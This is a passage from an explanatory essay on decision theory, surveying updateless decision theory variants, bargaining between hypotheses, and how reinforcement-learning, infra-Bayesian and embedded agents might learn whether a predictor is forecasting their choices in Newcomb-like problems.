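The same choice arises with any predictor. If Newcomb's predictor is a deterministic program, its forecast is a mathematical fact, like the digit. An agent whose prior contains the program's output takes both boxes, as the strong agent does against a weak predictor. An agent that knows the same rules takes only one box if its prior leaves the output open but ties it to the agent's own choice.

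Stories about decision problems tend to hide this, because the reader supplies the prior. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) notes that we are told how the coin landed in the story of the mugging, and we then give UDT a prior in which it might have landed either way. A real agent would more plausibly start with a very broad prior and learn about Omega from experience. Demski doubts that UDT can learn this way. To learn what world it is in, an agent needs a prior that includes many strange possibilities, and an updateless agent never stops giving them weight.

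His example is a planet of lizards who value updateful behaviour and richly reward anyone whose policy on Earth is to act as an updateful agent would. Suppose the prior gives the agent a probability ε of being on that planet, and the reward is worth R. A policy of paying Omega on Earth is worth $4,950 × (1 − ε), and a policy of refusing is worth R × ε. If ε is one in ten thousand and R is above about $49.5 million, the agent refuses, even when it can see that it is on Earth.

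Dai replied that ordinary Bayesian agents have the same problem, since such an agent might go without apples all its life in the hope of a reward after death. Demski thinks the problem is worse for UDT. Dai's comparison seems fair for rewards that no evidence could rule out, but an updateful agent that sees it is on Earth can at least ignore the lizards. Another reader said that the lizards matter only if worlds that reward a policy outweigh worlds that punish it. Demski agreed that he had overstated the case, but he still expects that imaginary worlds will often influence an agent with a broad prior more than its knowledge of its own world does.

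Demski also describes an endless version of the mugging. Every week Omega asks for $100 because of the same coin toss, and if the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have brought $10,000 every week. By the hundredth week the agent has paid $10,000 for the sake of an outcome that didn't happen. UDT keeps paying, because if one payment is worthwhile under the prior, so are a hundred. Demski expected readers to become uneasy, especially if the coin is a digit of pi. Several, including Dai, did not, and one compared the example to a single mugging with a recurring payment. Demski conceded that it persuades only people who already share his intuition.

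### Information against commitment

*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) presents the difficulty as a trade-off. An agent that lets a later choice depend on some piece of information can respond well to what it learns, but others who foresee this may exploit it. Ignoring the information prevents that exploitation, but the agent may then respond badly. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers head straight for each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who will swerve on seeing that the other won't is easy to bully, while one who will never swerve crashes into anyone equally stubborn. The better policy depends on how common stubborn drivers are, and the driver has to choose before finding out.

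Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent doesn't need to avoid information, because it can learn anything and respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but argues that the earlier self must still decide which responses to allow, and that no rule can make this decision well for every prior.

Agents with different priors may also make commitments that clash, as when both drivers in a game of chicken commit to not swerving. Soto expects Yudkowsky to answer that very intelligent agents would find a way to coordinate. Soto replies that greater intelligence makes agents better at tricking each other as well as at cooperating, much as getting better at Go doesn't make it easier to beat a copy of yourself. These objections don't undermine UDT for an agent that trusts its prior. But "be updateless" is incomplete advice for an agent that has reason to doubt its prior, and following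 it doesn't guarantee that agents with different priors will avoid conflict.

One of Soto's readers proposed that an agent should update on everything it calculates but not on what it observes. It would then pay when the mugging depends on a coin flip and refuse when it depends on a digit. Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematics of learning agents, takes a similar view. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. It gives up the average gain of $4,950 in muggings about digits, but the reader accepted this because such muggings are probably rare.

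Soto doubts that calculation and observation can be cleanly separated, and the digit example supports his doubt. Omega's announcement that the digit is even is an observation, so the agent would ignore it and pay. If the agent then calculated the digit itself, it would refuse. Omega therefore has to predict whether the agent will check the digit in order to know whether it will pay. Soto also worries that agents who ignore the distinction between calculation and observation could exploit those who follow it.

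### Revising the prior

Another response is to keep the updateless rule but let the agent correct its prior. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) consider agents that have failed to think of some possibility, rather than giving it a low probability. A closed-minded agent sticks to its plan when it becomes aware of such a possibility. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have started with had it thought of the possibility, and follows the best policy under that prior among those consistent with what it has already done.

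They illustrate this with a game of Chicken in which Alice moves after a predictor that has perfectly forecast her policy. A crash costs her 10, swerving when the predictor goes straight costs her 1, and making the predictor swerve costs her nothing. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that she would go straight regardless. A crazy one never swerves. If c is the prior probability that the predictor is crazy, then:

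Always go straight: −10 × c

Swerve if the predictor goes straight: −1

Swerving is better if c is above 1/10. Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans to go straight and is certain that the predictor will swerve, but she sees it go straight. She then considers that the predictor might be crazy. If she decides that she should have given this a probability of one half, she swerves.

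This differs from ordinary updating, which would make Alice swerve whatever c was. If she decides that c should have been 5%, she goes straight and probably crashes, because under that prior the policy loses 0.5 on average and swerving loses 1.

But a normal predictor can exploit her. If it foresees that seeing it go straight will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve, it goes straight, and she loses 1 where a closed-minded Alice would have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always both follow the policy that is best under its corrected prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer following the policy. An agent that refuses to reconsider whenever reconsidering would expose it to exploitation has to go straight at crazy predictors too.

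On its own, this does not help with the digit of pi. The agent had thought of both parities from the start, so it learns of no new possibility when it finds out that the digit is even, and it still pays. It might refuse if it heard for the first time of No-mega, who rewards refusers, and decided that it should have given No-mega a high enough probability. Macé and colleagues leave open the question of priors over mathematical facts, and of how an agent should set the probability of a possibility it has just thought of. One popular rule keeps the ratios between the old probabilities fixed, but it doesn't determine the new possibility's probability, and a new possibility can be a reason to change the old ratios.

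Demski goes further and would let the agent learn which prior is right. He imagines designers who want to give a machine the human prior but have only narrowed it down to two candidates, and the machine will be able to find out which is correct. If it stays updateless between them, it may sacrifice what matters under the correct prior to do better under the wrong one, so the designers should want it to update on which is correct. Demski thinks people are in the same position, since they are also still working out which prior to endorse.

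He sketches a condition called Eventual Learning. Let P_t be the agent's fully updated beliefs at time t. At each time t, the agent follows UDT with the older beliefs P_f(t) as its prior, where f(t) may lag far behind t but grows without limit.

For example, let f(t) be the square root of t, rounded down. Suppose Omega tells the agent in week 10 that a digit is even, and asks for $100 that week and every week after. The agent pays through week 99, when it is still using its beliefs from week 9, and stops in week 100, after spending $9,000. If Omega instead brings a new digit each week, the agent always pays, because its prior never includes a digit it has just heard about. Its prior does eventually include Omega's long record of honesty and the evidence that the agent does not live among lizards.

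An agent like this has a reason to rewrite itself, because before it learns the digit it would want to bind itself to pay forever. Demski accepts this and does not insist that rationality requires Eventual Learning. When he wrote the defence, he knew of no theorem showing that UDT agents would not rewrite themselves, and the theorems he and his colleagues later proved take the agent's prior as given. Soto objects that a predictor could punish agents for changing their prior, just as it could punish any other update. Demski answers that an agent can pay some of the time to get part of the benefit. In Soto's view, the agent must still choose between commitment and information at every request.

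### Bargaining between hypotheses

How often should the agent pay, if not always? Demski's defence ends with a small calculation. The agent has $500 and Omega will ask for $100 up to five times, always on the strength of the same coin. Treat the two sides of the coin as parties to a bargain, and maximise the product of the money that each ends up with:

| Payments | Money on the losing side | Money on the winning side | Product |
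|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

The agent pays twice. The idea of maximising a product comes from the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the agreement with the largest product of the parties' gains over what each would get without a deal.

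*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) turns this into a general rule. Divide the prior into hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on, and let π_b be the policy that an updateful agent would follow. Then:

Geometric UDT: choose the policy π that maximises Π [E(u | Hᵢ, π) − E(u | Hᵢ, π_b)]

The large Π stands for the product over all the hypotheses. Each bracket is the gain under one hypothesis if the agent follows the policy instead of updating.

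The proposal grew out of a puzzle about machines that have to learn what people value. Humans want the universe filled either with rainbows, worth 100, or with puppies, worth 90, and the machine gives each a probability of one half. It will soon see which is true. UDT's expected values depend on whether each hypothesis values only what happens in its own world or also what the machine would have made in the other:

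| Policy | Each hypothesis values its own world | Each hypothesis values both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Whichever humans want | 95 | 95 |
| Whichever humans don't want | 0 | 95 |

In the right-hand column, UDT makes rainbows even after seeing that people want puppies, but Geometric UDT does not. Making only rainbows gains 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and loses 90 under the puppy hypothesis, so the product is negative, whereas giving people what they want scores zero. One reader thought UDT was right, since hypotheses that don't depend on which world is actual give no reason to prefer puppies, which take more resources to make. Demski answered that people have true values, even if they don't know them, and that the machine will serve those values better by learning them. The reader is right if people have no true values beyond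 the even odds.

Geometric UDT refuses to pay when the coin is the digit of pi. The updateful policy is to refuse, which yields $0 whether the digit is even or odd. Relative to that policy, paying loses $100 if the digit is even and gains $10,000 if it is odd, so the product is −1,000,000, while refusing scores zero. A deal between the two hypotheses would have to benefit both, and paying only loses money under the even one. The same reasoning overturns the earlier calculation, which took ending up with no money at all as the fallback. If the fallback is instead to refuse and keep the $500, the agent never pays.

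The hypotheses can strike a deal if each has something to offer. Suppose that Omega also asks for $100 when the digit is odd, and when it is even gives the agent $80 if the agent would have paid on odd. Suppose too that both prizes shrink in proportion if the agent pays only some of the time. Let a be the probability of paying on "even", and let the agent always pay on "odd". The gains are:

Digit even: 80 − 100 × a

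Digit odd: 10,000 × a − 100

The product of the two hypotheses' gains is largest at a = 0.405, where the agent gains $39.50 on average if the digit is even and $3,950 if it is odd. Ordinary UDT pays on "even" but refuses on "odd", because paying on "odd" loses $10 on average when the two hypotheses are equally likely. This policy loses $100 if the digit is even and gains $10,000 if it is odd. Geometric UDT gives up most of the $10,000 so that the agent does no worse under either hypothesis than it would by updating.

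Such a policy still maximises expected utility under some prior, which Demski calls the fair prior, as distinct from the agent's honest prior. In this example, the probability of an even digit is 1/2 under the honest prior and 100/101 under the fair prior. Under the fair prior, an agent is indifferent between paying and refusing on "even", so paying only some of the time also maximises expected utility.

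A reader noticed that the formula fails when a policy loses money under both hypotheses, because two losses multiply to a positive number. If Omega asked for $100 whatever the digit was and never gave anything back, paying would score (−100) × (−100) = 10,000 and beat refusing. Ruling out policies that lose money under at least one hypothesis would fix this.

Demski is more concerned about pairs of hypotheses that rank policies in exactly opposite orders. Any policy that gains under one loses under the other, so a policy that avoids losses gains nothing under either. Those zero gains make the whole product zero, however large the gains under other hypotheses, and the rule is then indifferent between a large improvement and none. A single hypothesis under which Omega never appears would also make the product zero, since no policy for answering Omega can gain anything under it. Leaving such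 hypotheses out of the product would deal with that case. But if every hypothesis has an exact opposite, which Demski expects to be common with machine learning, any policy that gains under some hypotheses loses under others. He suggests requiring only that the policy be good under a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that very probably includes the true one.

The answer also depends on how the agent divides up its prior. If "even" and "odd" are separate hypotheses, the agent refuses to pay when the coin is a digit of pi. If they belong to a single hypothesis that gives each a probability of 1/2, paying has an expected gain of $4,950 under that hypothesis, so the agent pays. Demski offers a version of the rule that raises each gain to the power of its hypothesis's probability. This makes the rule less sensitive to the division, but it doesn't change the result here because paying can only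 lose money under the "even" hypothesis. The agent is updateless about whatever it leaves uncertain within a hypothesis, but it won't accept a loss under one hypothesis in exchange for a gain under another. Someone still has to decide whether the digits of pi should be uncertain within a hypothesis or divided between separate ones.

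## Agents that learn whether they are being predicted

In most thought experiments about predictors, the agent knows that a predictor exists and how accurate it is. Drivers, borrowers and programs seldom know this. But they may face the same kind of situation many times, and could try to infer from the results whether anyone is predicting their choices. Their success depends largely on whether they track the results of single acts or of whole policies.

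### When rewards depend on the policy

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and comes to prefer the actions that led to high rewards. The standard theory assumes that a reward depends only on the situation and the action. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) covers the case where the reward also depends on the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it picks each action.

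They illustrate this with a self-driving car that decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which style it has picked, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day. The results of this trial may well favour careful driving. But if many such cars drive carefully every day, people learn that the cars avoid risks and start cutting in front of them. Journeys then take much longer than they did on careful days in the trial, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The trial didn't predict this because it only measured careful driving when other drivers couldn't expect it.

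Bell and colleagues study value-based learners. Such a learner keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the large prize is 10 and the small one is 5. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, where p is the agent's own probability of one-boxing. The average rewards are:

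One box: 10p

Both boxes: 5 + 10p

The policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is to one-box every time, which earns 10 a round. But whatever p is, the average payoff the learner has recorded for two-boxing is 5 higher than the one for one-boxing. The learner therefore two-boxes more often, which lowers p and both averages. It ends up with 5 a round, and its occasional experiments with one-boxing earn almost nothing.

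The main theorem generalises this result. A policy is ratifiable if every action it ever takes is a best action for an agent with that policy. If a learner keeps trying every action, its estimates become accurate for any policy it settles on, and it increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate, then it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. In this Newcomb problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always two-box. A learner that stops experimenting early might keep one-boxing, but only because it no longer collects the evidence that would lead it to two-box.

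Some learners never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he predicts the traveller will be. The only ratifiable policy is to pick each city half the time. A learner that gives nearly all its probability to whichever city has the better record can't follow that policy, so it keeps switching. Learners that spread their choices more smoothly can do better. In a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, the best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. Simulated learners of this smoother kind usually found that policy if their randomness declined slowly enough.

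Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously to the policy. They also construct a problem with three actions in which even the smoother learners almost surely never reach it. In another example, an agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chooses moves with the same probabilities as the agent, and a loss subtracts ten times as much reward as a win adds. Simulated learners shifted from one move to another in longer and longer cycles, so even the long-run share of each move seemed never to settle.

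These failures depend on a predictor that knows the agent's probabilities but not the outcome of its next random choice. Suppose the predictor instead forecasts each act with accuracy q. When the agent experiments with one-boxing, it then usually finds the box full. One-boxing averages 10q and two-boxing averages 5 + 10(1 − q), so an ordinary learner finds one-boxing better if q is above 0.75. Bell and colleagues consider the first kind of predictor more realistic for AI systems, because someone with a program's source code can predict its probabilities even if its individual choices look random.

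One remedy is to record results for policies instead of acts. A learner that compared 5 + 5p for different values of p would settle on always one-boxing. Bell and colleagues mention earlier work on learners of this kind, and more recent methods that estimate reward as a function of the whole policy, but say it is not yet clear how practical these methods are.

### An agent that plans for the worst case

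*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Azam and colleagues, May 2026) reports experiments with an agent that does rate whole policies. The agent is based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator introduced in 2020 for agents whose world is too complex for any of their hypotheses to be exactly right.

An ordinary Bayesian agent has a single probability distribution over what might happen. An infra-Bayesian agent can have a set of distributions without assigning probabilities to them. It works out each policy's expected reward under every distribution in the set and chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward is highest. Where it has grounds for assigning probabilities, it averages in the usual way.

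In one experiment, the agent chooses between two levers. Before every round, an unknown mechanism resets their chances of paying out, keeping the first between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent pulls the second lever, which guarantees an average payout of at least 0.4. It keeps doing so even if the first lever pays better for many rounds, because the mechanism might lower the first lever's chance once the agent switches. A Bayesian agent has to pick a prior first. With a uniform prior it would also pull the second lever, but with some other priors it would pull the first.

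Like UDT, the rule for updating still counts reward from possibilities that an observation has ruled out. Each distribution in the set has a scale factor and an added constant, and the agent moves the reward it expected from the ruled-out possibilities into the constant. In counterfactual mugging with $10 and $100, if the agent does this separately for each policy, paying is still worth $45 after the coin has landed heads, against $0 for refusing. The heads branch contributes 0.5 × (−$10) to the value of paying, and the constant contributes 0.5 × $100.

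Aryal and colleagues tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, where there is nothing to observe before choosing. The transparent box holds 1, and the opaque box holds 10 if the predictor forecasts one-boxing. The agent picks a probability p of one-boxing. A predictor of accuracy α reads this policy and forecasts one-boxing with probability p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α). If α is 1, this equals p, and if α is 0.5, it is one half whatever the policy. The average reward is:

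10 × [p × (2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + p × (20α − 11)

A higher p helps if 20α > 11, so one-boxing is best when α is above 0.55 and two-boxing is best when α is below it. This threshold is the usual break-even accuracy when the sure prize is worth a tenth of the possible one.

| Accuracy α | Always two-box | Always one-box |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 9 |
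| 1 | 1 | 10 |

The agent compared a range of values of p. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, it consistently chose the best policy and earned the corresponding reward. The same approach found the best policies in the uneven version of Death in Damascus and in a coordination game.

However, the agent did not discover the predictor, because Aryal and colleagues gave it the whole payoff table and the predictor's accuracy in advance. Its beliefs never changed during the runs, and they say that in this setting "there is nothing to be learned". Since the agent knew the accuracy exactly, it also had no worst case to plan for. It calculated an ordinary expected reward for each policy, which updateless CDT and updateless EDT would maximise in the same way. The advantage over CDT that Aryal and colleagues describe therefore comes from rating policies instead of acts, and not from infra-Bayesianism's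 caution.

In a separate experiment, the agent does learn, but there is no predictor. One lever gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent has to find out which is which. In risky worlds, the better lever also sometimes gives a penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world. When 99% of worlds were risky, its median shortfall from the best policy was 9.6, while a Bayesian agent that had assigned a 1% probability to being in a risky world fell short by about 610. A Bayesian agent with the right prior did as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent fell short by 39.6 because of its caution, while a Bayesian agent with the right prior fell short by 0.4.

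To learn about a predictor, the agent would need several hypotheses about how its policy affects what it sees. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* defines such hypotheses, called laws. A law takes a whole policy and returns a set of weighted distributions over everything the agent might do and observe, so different laws can describe worlds with and without a predictor.

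For example, a Bayesian agent might give even odds to α = 0.5 and α = 0.9, one-box for ten rounds, and find nine full boxes. Each full box multiplies the odds in favour of the better predictor by 0.9/0.5, and the empty box multiplies them by 0.1/0.5. The final odds are 1.8⁹ × 0.2, or about 40 to 1.

### Treating one's own choices as evidence

A learner can also gather evidence from its own actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies idealised agents that do this. Each of an agent's hypotheses is a "universe", which describes how both the agent and its surroundings behave. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and updates on both.

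Its beliefs are decoupled if they treat its policy and its surroundings as independent:

P(policy and surroundings) = P(policy) × P(surroundings)

Otherwise they are coupled. For example, an agent may think that another player probably runs a similar program. If it learns that it is going to cooperate, it becomes more confident that the other player will too. It chooses the act that looks best after this kind of update, so it follows EDT with learned probabilities.

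Meulemans and colleagues prove a theorem about games that such agents repeat forever while seeing all of each other's moves. It assumes that each agent's prior gives some probability to the true universe, including the agent itself, and rules out no sequence of moves. The agents' predictions then converge on what actually happens, and eventually each agent does what is best by its own beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues call this a subjective embedded equilibrium. If the beliefs are decoupled, the agents end up close to an ordinary Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. With coupled beliefs, the agents may instead cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

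Whether they do depends on the prior. Suppose that two identical agents repeatedly play the dilemma with Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs. They care only about the current round, so neither tries to build a reputation. Each begins with probability c that the other is an exact copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same pool. With these payoffs, an agent cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

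Let m be the probability that a policy drawn from the pool would defect in all the rounds so far against an opponent that also defects. If the two players are copies, only one policy had to do this, and if they are independent, two did. After a run of mutual defection, the odds that they are copies are therefore:

c × m : (1 − c) × m², or c / ((1 − c) × m)

As the rounds go by, m falls towards the share of policies that would defect forever. When that share is one half, the twins eventually start to cooperate and never stop if c is above one third, and they defect forever if c is one third or less.

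This result is strange because the twins are copies in both cases and their moves match in every round. But a match is evidence of copying only if an independent player might have moved differently. Once nearly all the remaining policies always defect, the twins learn almost nothing from further matches.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity favours a high c. The description of a universe with two identical agents is roughly half as long as that of a universe with two different agents of similar complexity, and the priors they prefer give more weight to shorter descriptions. They prove that such priors always couple an agent's policy to its surroundings. This makes cooperation more plausible but does not guarantee that c exceeds the threshold in a given case.

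They present their theory as a way to capture some of FDT's insights without logical counterfactuals, because the agent is unsure which program it is running. But the theory also inherits EDT's problem with the termite letter. If an agent receives many such letters and sometimes pays and sometimes refuses, its records will show that the house was sound whenever the agent paid and infested whenever it refused. These records are accurate, and an agent that conditions on the letter and its act will pay.

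The theory is also far from a working program. Its ideal agents are incomputable, and the proof that they can consistently predict one another assumes that they all consult the same imaginary oracle. Meulemans and colleagues expect that any practical approximation would probably violate the assumption that the prior includes the truth.

### Learning where the arrows go

An agent with decoupled beliefs can learn to cooperate because of a false belief about causation. Meulemans and colleagues give such an agent the hypothesis that its environment copies its move, so that cooperating causes the other player to cooperate. The hypothesis is false because the other player chooses independently at the same moment. But it predicts a twin's moves correctly, and the agent learns to cooperate with a twin if it initially gives the hypothesis at least the probability that the embedded agent must give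 to facing a copy.

Stuart Armstrong had earlier proposed (a)causal decision theory, which deliberately uses such models. Like CDT, it cuts the arrows that lead into the agent's decision. The agent then considers graphs with extra arrows from the decision to any other node, learns from experience which graph predicts best, and applies CDT to that graph. The extra arrows need not represent physical causes. An arrow from today's decision to yesterday's forecast means only that the forecast varies with the decision.

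In one example, an agent repeatedly names 0 or 1, or stops playing. It wins 3 if its number differs from a near-perfect predictor's forecast and loses 1 if they match. A CDT agent treats the forecast as independent of its choice and names whichever number it thinks the predictor is less likely to have forecast. It therefore expects to gain at least 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 each round, but it loses almost every time. An agent following Armstrong's proposal soon finds that a graph with an arrow from its choice to the forecast fits the results better, and it stops playing. It learns in the same way to one-box in a repeated Newcomb's problem, and to cooperate with a copy of itself without having any concept of a copy.

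Armstrong expects such an agent to refuse to pay when it receives the termite letter, once it has enough experience to learn that its choice affects the letter but not the termites. The agent needs records of the times when no letter came, because if it recorded only the letters it received, it would wrongly add an arrow from its decision to the termites.

In counterfactual mugging, the agent refuses to pay because it decides only when the coin lands heads, so the graph has no decision node in the tails world from which to draw an arrow to the prize. Armstrong suggests using the agent's policy or its code as the node instead. The agent would also need that change against a predictor that reads only its probabilities. If the agent one-boxes at random now and then, the forecast does not vary with these individual acts, so the agent will find no arrow from its act to the forecast. It has to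 change its probabilities and see whether the forecasts change too.

### What experience cannot settle

The agent that found nine full boxes in ten might have been wrong to credit a predictor. Someone may fill the box nine times in ten whatever the agent does, in which case the agent should take both boxes. As long as it always one-boxes, it would expect the same results under either explanation. To tell them apart, it would have to adopt a policy of two-boxing for a while. A predictor with α = 0.9 would then fill the box only one time in ten. If the predictor is real, ten rounds of this test would earn about 20 instead of 90 with the payoffs in the table.

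An agent may never think such a test worthwhile. In the more general setting where agents must also learn what rewards they will get, Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies can be an equilibrium for some beliefs. For instance, an agent that believes any departure from its routine would be disastrous never departs from it, so it never finds out if it is wrong. Its beliefs can still be perfectly calibrated for everything it experiences. Coupled beliefs may make this worse, because the agent can take its own deviation as a sign that it lives in a bad universe. Forced exploration can correct such beliefs, but random experiments can also do lasting damage.

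Exploration can also mislead the agent, because a predictor may foresee it. If the agent one-boxes for a week as a test, a predictor that has its code may be able to tell that it plans to return to two-boxing. The predictor can then respond to the whole program, including that plan. The agent learns how the predictor treats agents that run week-long tests, which may differ from how it treats agents that always one-box.

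Some predictions happen only once. Nesov's Omega never comes back, so an agent has no earlier meetings with it to learn from. The agent could study what happened to others, but it would first have to learn which of them are similar enough to count as evidence. Even good records of other people may not show whether the agent is being predicted, because the forecasts might be based on something like Neal's bowling scores.

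In other cases the agent never sees the result. An agent whose twin is several light-years away may have to choose long before any report of the twin's move can reach it. Armstrong thinks his agent could come to cooperate in such cases only gradually, by first getting used to predictors whose forecasts it can check and then applying what it has learned to predictors whose forecasts it can't.
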